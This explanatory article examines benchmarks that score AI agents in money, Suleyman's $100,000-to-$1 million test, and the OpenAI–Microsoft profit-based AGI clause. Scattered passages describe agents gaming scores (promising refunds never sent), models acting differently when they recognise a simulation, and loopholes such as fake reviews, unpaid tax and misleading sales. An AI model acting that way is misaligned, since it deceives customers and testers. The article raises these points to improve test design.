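# Economic tasks as benchmarks of AI agent capability

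## What it means to score an agent in money

Money-scored benchmarks score AI systems in a currency, or as a share of paid work, rather than as a percentage of correct answers. They usually test AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads the state of a task, chooses an action and sees what happened. It acts through tools, other programs that let it send e-mail, search the web, place orders or move money.

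Researchers have built many tests that score AI agents in money since 2023, when Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed asking an AI system to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Some put a price on old freelance jobs, others simulate a shop, and a few give the agent a real bank account. The results often aren't comparable, even though they are all sums of money.

### Three kinds of score

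Imputed earnings credit an agent with what a client once paid a human for the same task, although nobody pays the agent. SWE-Lancer, a collection of programming jobs from the freelance site Upwork, scores agents this way. If a client paid $500 for a repair to an app, an agent whose repair passes the checks is credited with $500. The sum reflects how the market valued the work, but it doesn't show whether the client would have hired the agent, or at what price. The old price is also out of date if agents can do the repair for a few dollars.

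A simulated balance is the amount in an imaginary account at the end of a run in which a program plays the customers, the suppliers and the bank. *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which an agent runs a vending machine, is an early example, and by October 2026 there were many others. *AutoVend* (2026) lists tests built around a single online store, a cross-border shop, a supermarket and a group of up to four online stores with a shared warehouse, all scored mainly by the accumulated economic result. Nobody outside the simulation pays anything, so the simulator's designer decides how much customers want to buy and how hard suppliers bargain. But researchers can test every agent in the same market, as many times as they can afford.

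Realised profit is money from real customers or markets, less all costs. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop with paying customers in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic instructed Claude to "generate profits" and warned that a balance below $0 meant bankruptcy. Subtracting all costs is the hard part, and published figures often omit some.

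Each kind of score can have a fixed target, a sum that the testers set in advance as the pass mark, such as Suleyman's $1 million. It can also be open-ended, in which case more is always better and the testers rank the agents. This choice affects which strategy works best. Suppose an agent starts with $1,000 and passes at $2,000. It can stake everything on a fair coin toss and pass half the time with no commercial skill, and it has no reason to avoid the risk, because $0 and $1,999 both count as failures. If the score is instead the average balance over many runs, the same toss gains nothing, because the expected balance is still $1,000. But an average can be far from every individual result. Four runs that end at $500 and one that ends at $10,000 average $2,400.

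### The case for money

Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, founders of Andon Labs, which created Vending-Bench, give the fullest defence of scoring agents in money. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Petersson says "there's no ceiling" because an agent can always make more money, whereas nobody can score above 100% on an exam. He and Backlund add that percentage tests tend to stop being informative well before 100%, because many contain faulty questions and a gap between 92% and 93% may be just noise.

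I̶t is true that a dollar scale has no printed maximum.

A simulated vending machine sells to a limited number of simulated customers, so there must be a maximum balance an agent can reach, even if nobody knows what it is. Andon compares its models with an estimate of what a decent human operator would make, and Petersson thinks the theoretical best is higher than that.

A money score also combines many skills in one figure. In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk named after the test, Petersson (2026) describes an agent that must find suppliers, negotiate purchase prices, understand demand and set selling prices, making decisions that work together over time. Each job is very simple, as the original paper points out, but agents often get worse at them over a long run, which a set of separate short exams could miss. However, the total does not show which skill failed. According to *AutoVend*,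 final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and Andon's founders call it "very wasteful" to report the number and throw away the record of how the agent got there.

Policymakers and the public can also understand a shop's profit or loss without explanation. Petersson wants them to see that AI models are "way more than just chatbots". One speaker in the interview says an agent that turned a profit and won a meaningful share of some local market would be "a pretty convincing story".

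The last argument, that a paying customer is a judge the developer does not control, applies only to real businesses. Backlund says that humans are "out of distribution", meaning that they do things unlike anything in the simulation. Andon expected the agent in Anthropic's office to choose snacks and study sales figures. Staff asked it for strange speciality items instead, and most of what Andon learned came from those requests. The independence of these judges is questionable, though, because they worked for the company that made the model and some were presumably trying to trip it up.

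Andon also had a motive that has less to do with measurement. *Vending-Bench* describes acquiring capital as a capability with "dual-use potential", useful to honest and dishonest operators alike, and Petersson says people should monitor AI systems that can make money for themselves. Money itself is of interest for that purpose, but for most others it is a proxy for something else, so it matters how good a proxy it is.

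### Validity, reliability and Goodhart's law

Construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability its makers say it measures. A spelling test that a teacher reads aloud in a noisy room partly measures hearing. The validity of a money score depends on which ability it is meant to measure. A final balance is fairly direct evidence that an agent can accumulate money in the setting tested. It is weaker evidence of general intelligence, or of the long-term coherence that Vending-Bench set out to measure, because generous suppliers or practice on similar shops could also raise the balance.

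Reliability is the degree to which a repeated test gives the same result. Simulations can be run many times. On its *Vending-Bench 2* page, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the headline score as an average of five runs per model. Real businesses mostly can't be rerun, which Petersson calls the "N=1 problem", but models behave differently when they recognise a simulation. He concedes in the podcast that Andon, with one store and one café in operation, may not be able to say with statistical significance which models make a profit. He has been experimenting with a compromise in which the team copies the state of a real business into a simulation and replays it.

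Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. If inspectors judge a school by a single exam, the school will start teaching to that exam. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in a 1975 talk in Sydney about controlling the money supply. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In a later account, reproduced in the blog post *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" and recalls that the statistical relationships seemed to break down worst for the quantities the authorities had targeted. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that such a regularity may have been genuine but heavily dependent on the institutions of the period in which people collected the data.

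Two other scholars have a claim to the idea. The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort what it was meant to monitor. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities, now online as *'Improving ratings'* (2009).

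These statements cover several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, and each is easy to imagine in a shop that testers score by its bank balance.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law and the hardest to escape. An agent's score is its true quality plus noise, so picking the top scorers also favors lucky ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. If skill and luck are independent and normally distributed, the share of an agent's lead that reflects skill is, on average, the variance of skill divided by the sum of the variances of skill and luck. If the two variances are equal, an agent that finishes $1,000 above the average owes about $500 of its lead to skill. Testers who know the variances can discount the scores accordingly, but they still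 can't tell which agents were lucky.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a score moves outside the range where anyone has checked what it means. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their design limits. In a simulated shop, a balance of $5,000 may well reflect good purchasing, while $5 million probably reflects a bug. In causal Goodhart, the person in charge of the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link with the goal, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. A developer who quietly paid the shop's bills would similarly raise its balance without making the agent any better at running it.

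Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with aims of its own. An agent told to maximise its balance might promise refunds and never send them, much as some bounty hunters have collected the bounty without removing the pest. This is usually called gaming, which means getting the score in a way that does not need the ability being tested, or that the test's makers would reject.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. If they are common enough, optimising the measure can be counter-productive. Business windfalls seem a plausible source of such gaps, so the lack of a ceiling on scores,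 which Andon's founders like, may also be a liability.

### Counting all the costs

Some of these problems need clever statistics. Others need only honest bookkeeping. The full-cost profit of an agent's business is:

**profit = revenue − goods − fees − advertising − computing − uncharged help**

Goods are the stock the agent sells. Fees include rent, card charges, commissions and any wages the business itself pays. Computing is the cost of running the model. Uncharged help generally means any labour, computing, reputation or capital that the agent uses but the score does not subtract. Computing is listed separately here because it usually has a known price, so uncharged help covers only the rest, valued at what the business would have to pay for it.

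In a hypothetical shop, an agent sells 200 mugs in a month at $20 each. One of the developer's employees spends 20 hours packing parcels and calming unhappy customers, and nobody bills the shop for that time.

| One month in the mug shop | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Revenue | $4,000 |
| Goods | −$2,200 |
| Fees | −$400 |
| Advertising | −$600 |
| **Profit without the last two costs** | **$800** |
| Computing | −$500 |
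| Uncharged help (20 hours at $30) | −$600 |
| **Full-cost profit** | **−$300** |

The shop would be making a loss even though a press release could truthfully state that it took in $800 more than it spent on stock, fees and advertising. That verdict depends on the price put on the employee's time. After computing costs, $300 remains to pay for 20 hours of work, so the shop covers its costs only if that time is worth $15 an hour or less.

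An agent's computing costs can be nearly as large as its revenue. Petersson's slides show that Andon's San Francisco store, run by a series of Claude models, had revenue of $17,194 between 4 March and 22 June 2026. Over the same period it used $15,744 worth of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies bill for their models), leaving $1,450 for stock, rent and staff.

Andon's chart for its Stockholm café shows profit excluding fixed costs, and the store's dashboard describes the rent as unrelated to the model's performance. Excluding these costs is reasonable when comparing two managers of the same premises, neither of whom chose the lease, but the resulting figure doesn't show that an agent can run a profitable business. Token prices can also change, so listing each cost separately is more useful than giving a single total, because readers can then substitute their own prices.

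### Four questions for every case

An agent's score in money may be an old freelance fee, a simulated balance, sales or profit. If it is profit, the score also depends on what the testers subtract.

The meaning of a score in money depends on who pays. The payer may be a simulated customer, an employee of the developer or a stranger who could shop elsewhere, or there may be no payer at all. A stranger's payment is the best evidence that the agent has offered something of value, though a stranger may also pay out of curiosity or because the agent misled them.

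One profitable month could be luck. Repeating the test several times under the same conditions gives some idea of how much the result varies, if the testers report the individual results as well as the average.

The do-nothing baseline is the score an agent would get by never acting, and it can be surprisingly high. An account that opens with $10,000 and carries no fees still holds $10,000 at the end, or $12,000 if the money is in shares that rise by a fifth. In the mug shop, an agent that never opened for business would have had no costs and finished the month at $0, $300 better than the agent that sold 200 mugs.

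## Turning $100,000 into $1 million: Suleyman's modern Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested judging a machine by whether it could pass for a human in a typed conversation. Suleyman, who by 2023 was running the start-up Inflection AI, thought chatbots had made this test obsolete. He proposed a replacement, the modern Turing test, in a column for *MIT Technology Review* that July and in his book *The Coming Wave* that September. The AI is told to "go make $1 million" by selling online within a few months, starting with only $100,000, according to Information Age's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money*, which quotes the column.

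### The task and the help allowed

Suleyman expects the AI to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. *Touring the Turing Test again*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a Bloomberg report on the book that gives a more concrete version. The AI finds an opportunity in online retail, draws up blueprints for a product, finds a manufacturer on a site like Alibaba and sells the product on Amazon or Walmart.com, with a listing it wrote.

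AI models could do only a small part of this in 2023. That March, the writer Jackson Fall gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, a budget of $100 and told it to act as an entrepreneur called HustleGPT. It produced a plan for him to buy a cheap domain name and set up a website about eco-friendly products, with links to merchants such as Amazon. Suleyman thought GPT-4 was already good at outlining a strategy and drafting some copy, and he wanted a test that required much more.

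Suleyman would let a human "approve various points, open a bank account, actually sign on the dotted line", as Analytics India Magazine's *AI to Generate $1 Million On its Own in 3-5 Years* quotes him, but the AI must do the actual work. Bank accounts and signatures are legal formalities, but the permission to approve "various points" is much vaguer and, if read generously, could let a human make most of the important decisions.

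Suleyman calls an AI that could pass this test artificial capable intelligence (ACI), meaning a program that can set goals and achieve complex tasks with minimal human intervention. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, would match or exceed all human cognitive abilities. In 2023 he thought AGI was a distant possibility that took up too much of the industry's attention, while ACI seemed closer and more useful to watch for. He imagined a company connecting such a system to its records and letting it sell, manufacture, hire and plan, with a small team of human managers checking its work.

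Suleyman wants to test action mainly because conversation is such weak evidence of ability. In Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, he complains that Turing's test shows nothing about what a system can do or understand, or whether it can plan over long periods. He says there that he wants to find out whether the machine can have a meaningful impact on the world, not whether it is intelligent "as such". Online business is a convenient test because most of the world's economic output passes through screens that an AI could use. A pass would be "a warning that we are in a new phase for AI".

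### Later versions and forecasts

*Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reported a shorter version of the test on 6 January 2026. Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, asked whether an agent could take $100,000 and "legally turn it into $1 million". This version adds the word "legally", which closes an obvious gap, but drops the retail platform and the deadline. Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead* (2023) had joked that an Excel script that studied mutual fund performance could pass, given enough time. At a return of 8% a year, it would need about 30 years, which is far too slow for the original test but acceptable under the new wording. Suleyman presumably didn't mean to allow that, since a month later he was still talking about inventing a product and building a business.

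His forecasts have also changed. The book, as quoted in Bayesian Investor's review *The Coming Wave* (2023), distinguishes a pass with a few minor human interventions from a fully autonomous one. He later expected a pass within two years, according to *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), a set of notes on a podcast interview. The most recent forecast comes from Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), which summarizes a *Financial Times* interview, so it is less certain than it would be if it came from a transcript.

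| Date of forecast | What Suleyman expected | Due by | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 (Fortune) | A pass within two years | June 2025 | Missed |
| September 2023 (Bayesian Investor) | A pass with a few minor human interventions within a year | September 2024 | Missed |
| September 2023 (Bayesian Investor) | A fully autonomous pass, probably within three to five years | September 2026 to September 2028 | Open |
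| December 2025 (*Moonshots EP 216*) | A pass within two years | December 2027 | Open |
| February 2026 (Stellar Moments) | A pass "this year" | December 2026 | Open |

"Missed" here means that no well-documented pass appears to have happened by the forecast date. In June 2023, a Language Log commenter using the name Chester Draws suspected that the intelligence Suleyman wanted "will always be 2 years into the future". Two and a half years later, the forecast was again for two years ahead, though the forecast for 2026 has a shorter horizon and will soon be easy to check.

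Others have been more sceptical about the date. Traders on Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet with play money, at one point gave a 15% chance that someone would credibly report a pass by August 2026. The question, *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, has stricter rules than Suleyman's column.

*Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, from entrepreneur Peter Diamandis's newsletter Metatrends, presents Truth Terminal as an AI that has already passed. Truth Terminal is an AI account whose cryptocurrency wallet reportedly rose from $50,000 to over $1 million after it promoted a joke coin. It didn't pass the 2023 test, because it designed no product and sold nothing on a retail platform, and the $1 million was the market value of the wallet's holdings. The 2026 wording excludes it less clearly.

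### Objections to the test

Hackaday objects that most people would fail the test: "By that measure, most of us aren't intelligent, either." Language Log adds that many capable people would refuse to take part, or would be bad at developing products if they did.

This objection would be decisive against a definition of intelligence, but Suleyman said he was testing something else. A test can be informative when somebody passes even if failure means very little. Few people can win a chess tournament, but we still learn something about those who do. The objection does show that failure, which is often read as a lack of ability, is weak evidence of it. An agent that turned $100,000 into $300,000 in four months would fail, even though it would be better at running a shop than nearly everyone.

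The high bar also makes it hard to say what level of ability the test corresponds to. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) places Suleyman's concept roughly at its "Competent AGI" level, which means at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. But the median skilled adult almost certainly couldn't make $900,000 on Amazon in a few months, and an agent that could wouldn't necessarily be any good at other cognitive tasks.

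Language Log points out that a lawyer might define ACI as managing a lawsuit, a psychologist as designing, running and publishing an experiment, and a builder as planning a home renovation. All of these need long plans and negotiation with other people, and it isn't obvious why selling products should represent the others. Suleyman himself doesn't think it represents every kind of task. In *Moonshots EP 216*, he says he expects science to be harder for AI than business, because science requires new knowledge while business has plenty of recorded data to learn from.

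Gizmodo's *DeepMind Co-Founder Wants the ‘New Turing Test’ to Be Based on How...* objects to using money as the measure. An AI might create a product that sells, but the test doesn't measure whether the product is good or helps anyone. Morris and colleagues also worry that giving an AI profit as its only target could introduce alignment risks, where the AI pursues profit in ways its makers never wanted. They like the emphasis on complex, real-world tasks, which may be closer to what people value than many existing benchmarks are.

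Kenny Easwaran gives the best defence of the test in the comments on Language Log. He thinks it shows whether a system will make a big difference in the world by itself, because anything that can "reliably" turn $100,000 into $1 million will soon have a lot of wealth and power. He doesn't consider it a reasonable test of human-level intelligence. This is probably the most sensible reading of Suleyman's proposal, but it requires a system to succeed reliably, and Suleyman asks for only one success.

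### How often luck would pass

It is unclear how easily an agent with no skill could pass the test by luck. Hackaday asks how often the AI would have to succeed, noting that people who have made $1 million often go on to start companies that fail. Seth, another commenter on Language Log, gives the example of novelty gifts, where almost everything fails but a product that catches a trend can make a fortune.

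Suppose a gambler starts with $100,000 and makes only fair bets, in which average gains equal average losses, until reaching $1 million or going broke. A group of 1,000 such gamblers would start with $100 million and, because the bets are fair, would also finish with $100 million on average. Each winner needs $1 million, so on average at most 100 of the 1,000 can win. Each gambler's chance of winning is therefore at most 1 in 10.

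The same argument in symbols, with *p* as the chance of finishing with $1 million, is:

***p* × $1,000,000 ≤ $100,000, so *p* ≤ 0.1**

No betting system can give a gambler more than a 10% chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million, provided that the bets are fair and the gambler can't lose more than the original $100,000. The gambler can easily reach this limit by putting everything on a single bet that pays back ten times the stake one time in ten. Casino margins and trading fees push the chance below 10%, while investments that tend to grow raise it slightly. If investments gained 4% on average over the period of the test, the limit would be 10.4%.

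A single pass by an agent that somebody chose in advance is therefore moderately good evidence of skill. The evidence gets much weaker when many agents try. If 30 gamblers each have a 1-in-10 chance and their bets are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 4%. The chance that at least one passes is:

**1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%**

With seven gamblers, the chance of at least one winner is slightly better than even. A developer who wanted a headline could get one cheaply. Thirty stakes cost $3 million, but if the bets are fair, an average of three gamblers win $1 million each, so the developer can expect to get the $3 million back. The publicity would still be affordable if the bets were slightly worse than fair.

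The same thing can happen without dishonesty. If 30 start-ups each try once and only the successful one writes about it, readers will see a single agent that passed on its first attempt. Readers need to know the number of attempts as well as the number of passes, so developers would need to register each attempt publicly before spending any money, and report the failures. Luck alone would produce three passes in 30 attempts on average, and would produce seven or more less than 3% of the time.

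These figures assume the attempts are independent. If all thirty agents sold the same toy, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one pass would fall towards 10%.

Repeating the trial is a more direct check. A gambler passes two trials out of two at most 1 time in 100, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But the testers have to name the agent beforehand. If 30 gamblers each take the test twice, the chance that at least one of them passes both times can be as high as 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, and the testers could easily single out that gambler afterwards. The second trial also needs a new product and new customers, because otherwise the agent can keep selling the first trial's lucky hit. The Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight similarly required two flights.

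If the test requires two passes, good agents will often fail it. An agent that could pass half the time would be an extraordinary trader or shopkeeper, but it would pass twice in a row only 1 time in 4. Running more trials and publishing the success rate would be fairer, although each extra trial takes months and puts another $100,000 at risk.

### Loopholes in the wording

Apart from luck, six gaps in the wording of Suleyman's 2023 instruction would each let an AI agent pass without showing much capability. A rule could close each gap.

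"Make $1 million" could refer to sales, the final balance or profit. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* interprets it as a profit of $1 million. Fortune describes turning $100,000 into $1 million, which is a profit of $900,000. The news site Verdict describes the AI growing the money "through a series of investments", which is a different task.

Sales are by far the easiest measure to inflate. An agent could buy phones for $500 and sell them for $475, in about 15 batches over a few months. After selling 2,106 phones, it would have just over $1 million in sales but would have lost $52,650, more than half its stake, before fees. Selling at a loss takes no commercial skill, so the test should count profit after all costs, including computing and unpaid help. Manifold's question partly does this by requiring net income of at least $1 million within 12 months.

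An agent's profits may owe more to an existing audience or brand than to its own work. If a developer with millions of followers let an agent sell them T-shirts, the agent might choose the designs competently, but the followers would be the main reason the business succeeded. Buying a business has a similar effect. Gil (2026) reports in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* that Skyfall AI plans to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and let its AI run much of it. Skyfall wants a business with a real product and paying customers. This may be a good test of management, but the revenue would be weak evidence of whether the AI could have built the business.

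Suleyman's test could require the agent to start a new brand with no customers and pay the market price for any promotion by its developer. Publicity about the experiment is harder to control for, since some people will buy a product just because an AI is selling it. The testers could at least report how many customers came from news coverage or the developer's accounts.

An agent's profit could depend on hidden human work. For example, an experienced merchant could ask the agent for 20 product ideas and approve the only good one. The agent would have come up with the idea, but the merchant would have supplied the judgement. One commenter on Hackaday expected most people to cheat in a similar way, by having a human follow an AI's instructions to make the money.

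Manifold's rules are a good model for this test. The AI may hire people or use volunteers, but it must make the final decisions. If it employs a designer, it has to decide whether the design is good enough or approve some other way of deciding. The system's owners may do only what the law requires a human to do. A public log of every human action would let others check this, and the agent's accounts should include a fair wage for the time those actions take.

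The 1-in-10 limit no longer holds if an agent can borrow money and lose it without repaying. Suppose a gambler adds a $400,000 loan to the original $100,000. If the test counts everything in the account, fair bets will turn that $500,000 into $1 million half the time. Subtracting the loan from the final balance raises the target to $1.4 million, but the chance of reaching it is still 5 in 14, or about 36%, if the lender absorbs the loss when the bets fail.

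Some loans are less obvious than this. A supplier who accepts payment in 60 days is lending to the agent, and so is a customer who pays for a product that doesn't exist yet. An agent could collect $1 million in advance orders and claim to have passed the test without making anything. Testers could subtract all debts and undelivered orders from the balance. They could also restore the 1-in-10 limit by capping the total that the agent can lose, including other people's money, at $100,000.

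An agent could fairly easily increase its profit by selling counterfeit handbags, inventing reviews or not paying sales tax. Suleyman's 2026 wording rules these out in principle, but he doesn't specify who checks or when. Complaints and tax bills often arrive well after the test's few months are over. An independent accountant and a lawyer should examine the business some time after its last sale, and nobody should announce a pass until they have finished. They should also check the business against the platform's policies, since a shop can break Amazon's rules without committing a crime.

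An agent can also make money at other people's expense. In a complaint, the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleges that a company called Empire sold "automated" Amazon and Walmart stores and claimed to use "AI machine learning" to maximise their revenue. Packages typically cost between $10,000 and $125,000, plus working capital. According to the complaint, most buyers lost their entire investment, and the platforms suspended nearly all the stores for policy violations.

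Someone selling stores for $100,000 each needs only ten customers to take in $1 million, even if every store fails. Making such sales illegal wouldn't be enough, because an agent could sell equally bad investments with honest warnings in the small print. If an agent sells something as a way to make money, the testers should deduct buyers' losses from the agent's profit. The developer should also fund every attempt itself, so that it can't take credit for one success after outside investors have covered the losses on 29 failures.

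## OpenAI and Microsoft's $100 billion profit definition of AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its main corporate backer, reportedly agreed in a contract that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. That is 100,000 times the $1 million target Suleyman proposed. Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

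### From useful work to profit

OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is economic but includes no dollar figure. It is also unclear whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, and whether a system would count if it outperformed a person at ten times the cost.

The vagueness began to matter in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which is almost identical to the charter's. According to The Information, a technology news site, Microsoft's executives had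 few reservations about the AGI provision in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

The evidence for the profit test is weaker. In December 2024, The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the companies. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the key passage, which says OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. Documents OpenAI had given investors put those profits at about $100 billion.

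Later summaries changed the meaning of this passage. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumes the figure means annual profits, but the passage refers to a total. Slashdot's *What is AGI?* sets the threshold at the point when AI "generates" the money, while the passage requires only the ability to generate it. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit condition as an addition to the charter's wording, which would require a system to meet both.

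The $100 billion figure probably came from OpenAI's finances. OpenAI had capped the returns of its early investors. A Microsoft memo from January 2023, which lawyers discussed at the Musk trial, gave Microsoft a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. Another $8 billion for other early investors would bring the total to $100 billion, but this calculation is a guess. California Insider reports that Microsoft's target was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation. Four such increases would take it above $190 billion. If the AGI threshold was tied to the returns investors could claim, it would have risen too.

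On this reading, $100 billion was roughly what OpenAI would need to make to pay its early investors in full, and the contract used the term AGI for that point. The figure did not come from an estimate of what an AGI could earn.

### Who gained from an early or late AGI

Microsoft had built products such as Copilot on OpenAI's technology, and its access would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, according to a Reuters report in Arab News, *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). Microsoft also took 20% of OpenAI's revenue. A Microsoft executive said at the Musk trial that the company had collected roughly $9.5 billion in total through the relationship, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI stood to gain control over its most valuable technology, and a strong bargaining position well before that. The stakes may have been smaller, however, because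 a source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030.

When a threshold triggers legal rights, each side has a reason to interpret the evidence in its own favor. OpenAI gained from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, so neither was a good judge of whether AGI had arrived, even if both were sincere. Their opinions in 2025 matched their interests. OpenAI's executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, according to people familiar with the matter cited by OODA Loop. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called self-proclaimed AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Microsoft asked OpenAI to remove the clause, and OpenAI refused.

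It is odd that OpenAI's executives could think they were close to AGI, since the company was losing money and was nowhere near having made $100 billion in profit. They may have thought that their systems would soon be able to make that much, which is much easier to claim because it is a forecast. Or they may not have been relying on the profit test at all, since Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. The published accounts don't explain how that power fitted with the profit test.

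The word "ability" also affects Microsoft's risk. If OpenAI had to make the profits first, Microsoft would lose access to the technology at about the time OpenAI could afford to pay Microsoft's full return. If a credible forecast was enough, Microsoft could lose access years before OpenAI could pay.

A strict test of money already earned would have created a different problem, in line with Goodhart's law. OpenAI could have reached the target sooner by raising prices and cutting spending on research and data centres, which would probably have delayed AGI in the charter's sense. Microsoft also had some influence over the result, because it was OpenAI's main supplier of computing and its 20% share of OpenAI's revenue reduced any profit.

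### Why profit is a weak measure of capability

A company's profit depends on how good its product is, but also on prices, the number of customers, investment, competition and accounting choices. A hypothetical chatbot company with 100 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month takes in $24 billion a year. If it spends $10 billion on computing and $4 billion on staff, its profit is $10 billion. Each row below changes one thing about the business and keeps the AI model the same.

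| Change to the business | Revenue | Costs | Annual profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $24bn | $14bn | $10bn |
| A rival forces the price down to $10 | $12bn | $14bn | −$2bn |
| Subscribers double, and so does the cost of computing | $48bn | $24bn | $24bn |
| The company buys $40bn of data centres and spreads the cost over five years | $24bn | $22bn | $2bn |
| It buys the same data centres and spreads the cost over eight years | $24bn | $19bn | $5bn |

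The price cut turns a large profit into a loss, although subscribers get the same answers as before. A lab that gave away an excellent model would do even worse, while a mediocre chatbot with a famous name and a billion users could be very profitable. The threshold that The Information described apparently had no deadline, so a product that made a steady profit of $5 billion a year would reach $100 billion in 20 years without ever improving.

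The two rows on data centres differ only in how long the company's accountants expect the equipment to last. In both, the company makes $10 billion from subscribers in the first year and pays out $40 billion, so its cash flow is much worse than its profit. The accountants' estimate affects a cumulative profit target less than an annual one, because they eventually charge the whole $40 billion against profit. If the company buys nothing else, its total profit reaches $100 billion after 14 years on either schedule.

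OpenAI's finances show how sales and losses can grow together. In 2024, according to Thurrott, it was on track for roughly $4 billion in revenue and had never made a profit. It didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, and Windows Central reports that its losses before then could reach $44 billion. In October 2025, Microsoft's stake of about 27% was worth around $135 billion, which values the whole company at about $500 billion. Investors were paying for profits they expected many years later. That month, OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. A company that expects its models to improve quickly has good reason to spend this way, so fast progress can delay profit.

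Nadella testified that Microsoft also gave OpenAI a discount on computing early on, so OpenAI paid less for it than an unrelated customer would have.

### The case for the profit clause

Thurrott calls the definition "patently ludicrous", and it is as a scientific definition of intelligence, but the two companies were writing a contract. Willison points out that an agreement that depends on AGI needs something more concrete than the charter's wording. Profits are a practical test because auditors check them every year. There is no such audit of whether a system outperforms humans at most valuable work, and a judge deciding that would face weeks of contradictory expert testimony.

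OpenAI also couldn't have made $100 billion simply by announcing it. Looser milestones are much easier to meet, especially if a company defines them only when it claims to have reached them. For example, The Decoder reports that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, want to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and say they will "define what that means" at that point.

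An economic argument also supports the clause. A system that did most economically valuable work better than people should be able to earn enormous sums, unless rivals had equally good systems and drove the price down. If OpenAI had claimed AGI while its systems showed no prospect of making much money, Microsoft would have had good reason to doubt it. The profit condition works better as a check on a premature claim than as a way of detecting AGI, which fits The Decoder's account of it as an extra requirement.

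Whether such a check is desirable depends on whether it is worse to declare AGI falsely or too late. A false declaration would hurt Microsoft, while a late one would be worse for OpenAI, which had insisted on the original cut-off, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. If the test had required profits already earned, Microsoft could have kept its rights to a real AGI for years while the money accumulated.

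The reported wording undermines the best part of this defence. Auditors can check what a company has earned, but judging what its systems are able to earn requires forecasts of prices, customers and costs. To be checkable and to make AGI hard to declare at will, the clause would have needed to specify a fixed sum of audited profit, and The Information's account doesn't describe one.

### The expert panel and the 2026 amendments

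The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI was restructuring its for-profit business and needed Microsoft's consent. It required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, so much less depended on the panel's decision. A verified AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

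A panel can consider evidence that never appears in a company's accounts, such as how well a system does unfamiliar work. It still needs a definition to apply, and people have argued over whether someone met far more precise conditions for a prize. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticized the companies for not disclosing the panel's members, its criteria or what they meant by AGI. The announcement didn't mention profits, so it is unclear whether the panel replaced the profit test or was meant to apply it.

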